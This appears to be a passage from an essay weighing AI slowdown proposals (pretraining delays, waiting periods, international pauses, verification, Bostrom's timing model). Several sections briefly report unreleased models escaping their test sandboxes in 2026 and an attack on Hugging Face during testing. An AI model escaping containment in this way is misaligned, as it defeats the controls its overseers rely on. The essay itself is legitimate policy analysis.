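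Pacing by capability also requires an agreed measure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI can become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing these limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its models more capable.

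The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder because it also restricts harmless research, but an inspector could check compliance without judging how dangerous a model is.

### What the extra time would be for

A delay would achieve little if everyone spent it waiting. Amodei wants developers to use the time for alignment research, because current models are capable enough to be "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI.

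Anthropic has already done some of this work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from developing capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, is moving more than 100 others, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such repairs need people and time more than new ideas, so even a few extra months could be useful. Christiano's estimate that protecting training methods from theft would take 6 to 12 months also supports this.

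Nobody knows how long solving alignment would take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland thinks a very small risk would require many years of slowdown. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting his optimistic view without arguing for it. That criticism is fair, but Lifland can't derive his "many years" from any established theory either, so both are guessing how hard alignment is.

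Unlike a simple delay, a waiting period gives safety researchers a head start with each new model, provided the company has enough of them to use it. Under Anthropic's version, people working on safety and security can use a new model immediately, while those improving capabilities have to wait.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used to test it. Axios described this as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. In September, Altman talked to employees about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) expected that the companies would find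 it difficult to agree.

The escape on 20 September led to a second pause, which lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause stopped training and evaluation of the most capable models but did not affect ChatGPT. OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the agent had escaped, 北京商报 reports. The run's rewards had already penalised such escapes, so the company planned to start a new run with further alignment measures. It also said it might have to pause again.

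Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, though rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

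Some people doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and meant to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions without relying on a whistleblower.

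### Why six weeks could shrink to two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week's postponement would be only a sixth of the time Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic recovers most of the time lost in the six-week delay because it delayed one pretraining run and did not stop its research. During the delay, researchers can keep improving algorithms and running experiments, with help from the models they already have. They can also improve those models with more reinforcement learning. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned, so the new model may be better than the one they would have trained in November.

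A waiting period has more effect because it slows the research itself and applies to every new model. If better models doubled the speed of research every year, researchers who had to use a model 60 days behind the best one would work about 11% more slowly. If progress accelerated until the speed doubled every 60 days, the same wait would halve it. The waiting period would therefore slow research only slightly at first, and most when self-improvement was fastest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table compares their results with Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones.

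| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for the two earlier milestones) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These numbers suggest that Amodei's proposals fall short of his own target, since he wants a year or two and 126 days is about a third of a year. But the numbers come from the same model, so they don't confirm one another, and Lifland's are medians of very wide ranges. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period under Amodei's plan, as Lifland recommends.

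Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that slowing AI development is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he decided that 85 was more accurate, and he wants to stop the car. Slowing down would help a little more than Häggström suggests, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing to 50 would shorten it by 69%, although slowing to 85 would shorten it by only 11%. A slower driver is safer if the edge becomes visible in time to brake. Pacing likewise helps only if developers can see a danger before they reach it, as OpenAI's monitor did in September.

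### Whether China would overtake

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would not join it. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year's pause in the United States alone could erase that lead. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's answer as being that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, including tighter controls on chip exports.

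The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. Lifland argues that if safety needs many years and the lead is at most one, only an international agreement can provide enough time. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

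A pause would be a convincing signal because it would require a large sacrifice. But it would also give China a reason to prolong the talks, since the American lead would shrink with every month of negotiation. Negotiators could reduce this problem by announcing an end date and extending the pause only if China took steps of its own. Christiano wants a pause for a different reason. He thinks it should last until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such a pause could easily last longer than the American lead.

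Some signs suggest that China might negotiate. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

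Neither the essay nor the hotline is close to an agreement on limits. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and a hotline helps after something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, governments will not have that long to negotiate. But the essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never consider slowing down. A misaligned Chinese AI would endanger China too, so they could see a reason for caution even if they didn't trust the United States.

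### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

A company or country that suspects its rivals of cheating will be tempted to cheat as well. Within the United States, embedded evaluators could watch training runs and examine the records. To check each other's compliance, China and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which may contain military and commercial secrets. Amodei proposes agreements with authoritarian governments only to the extent possible, and says supporters of such agreements must take the difficulty of verification seriously.

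Large training runs are easier to detect than research on algorithms because they need a great many chips and a lot of electricity, while a small team in an ordinary office could develop a better algorithm. Better algorithms also make any limit on chips less effective over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer needs only a ninth as many chips for the same result, so the limit would have to keep falling to stay effective.

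Verification can be imperfect as long as it detects cheating before the cheater gains an important advantage. If a hidden project would take a year to produce a dangerous lead, there would be time to respond if inspectors found it within six months. But if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a large one within weeks, the same inspectors would be too slow. Verification would therefore be easier to arrange before AI research is fully automated, which is another argument for starting early.

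### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Rules can protect large companies from competition even if nobody intends it. If an approval costs $50 million, that is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $50 billion, but half of sales for one that sells $100 million. Regulators who rely on a few companies for expertise may also come to see the industry as those companies do.

Amodei's main answer is to exempt companies that are not near the frontier. This would protect most small developers, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Both provisions would make it harder for a large company to use a weak federal law to avoid stricter state rules or liability.

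The remedies favour different companies. A costly approval process is hardest on small companies. A waiting period mainly restrains the leader, because only a model significantly more capable than existing ones would trigger it. Companies that were behind could then catch up. This is good for competition, but it could increase the number of companies with dangerous models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, so their plan for shared limits would have to preserve some competition.

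According to 虎嗅网, Hinton says that large AI companies usually support "reasonable regulation" until somebody proposes a particular rule. This makes it less likely that they would welcome just any regulation as protection from competitors, though they could still welcome rules they had helped to write.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, everyone who died during a delay would miss the benefit.

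His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching it. Without one, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With one that worked, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens life on average when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

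which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Besides the extreme option of never launching, Bostrom considers waiting while people make AI safer. In his model, launching immediately is usually best if the initial risk is low, and a delay of a few years is typically best if it is higher. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

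In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI but not his advice about what to do next. A weakness of Bostrom's plan is that it assumes people can safely pause between building AGI and deploying it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and a more capable model could do much more damage before it was deployed.

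The paper also counts only the interests of people already alive. In a reply posted under an online version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Someone who also values future generations will accept much longer delays, as Bostrom argued in 2003. If humanity could last another million years, a year's delay would sacrifice about a millionth of the future that extinction would destroy.

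### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that *p* is the risk of catastrophe without a delay, *q* is the risk after one, and *c* is the share of the future's value that the delay costs. If a catastrophe destroys all of that value, a delay is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × (1 − c) > 1 − p

Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If the delay also reduced the future's value by 1%, the expected value would be 0.92 × 0.99, or about 0.911, compared with 0.90 without the delay. If it reduced the future's value by 3%, the expected value would be 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.892, which is worse than not delaying. The break-even point is a reduction of about 2.2%.

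Bostrom's figures give a rough idea of how much people alive today would lose from a delay. His 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. If those people lose everything they could have gained from the launch, and the survivors lose almost nothing by waiting, the total loss is a little under 1% of the possible gain, and the delay is worth it. But his timing model assumes that everyone faces the same constant risk of dying each year, which must be 2.5% for people to live another 40 years on average. At that rate, the loss is slightly too large to justify the delay. The constant risk overstates deaths during a short delay because most people alive today are not close to death.

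Short delays need to reduce risk by much less to be worthwhile. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of 126 days. At 0.76% a year, the loss would be about 0.26%, so the waiting period would be worthwhile if it lowered a 10% risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Even Anthropic's delay could be worthwhile, because postponing dangerous capabilities by 2 or 3 days also postpones the benefits very little.

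The calculation is much less favourable if a slowdown raises the risk. Suppose careful companies waited a year, a careless competitor took the lead, and the chance of catastrophe rose from 10% to 12%. The expected value would fall from 0.90 to 0.88 even if the delay had no other drawback.
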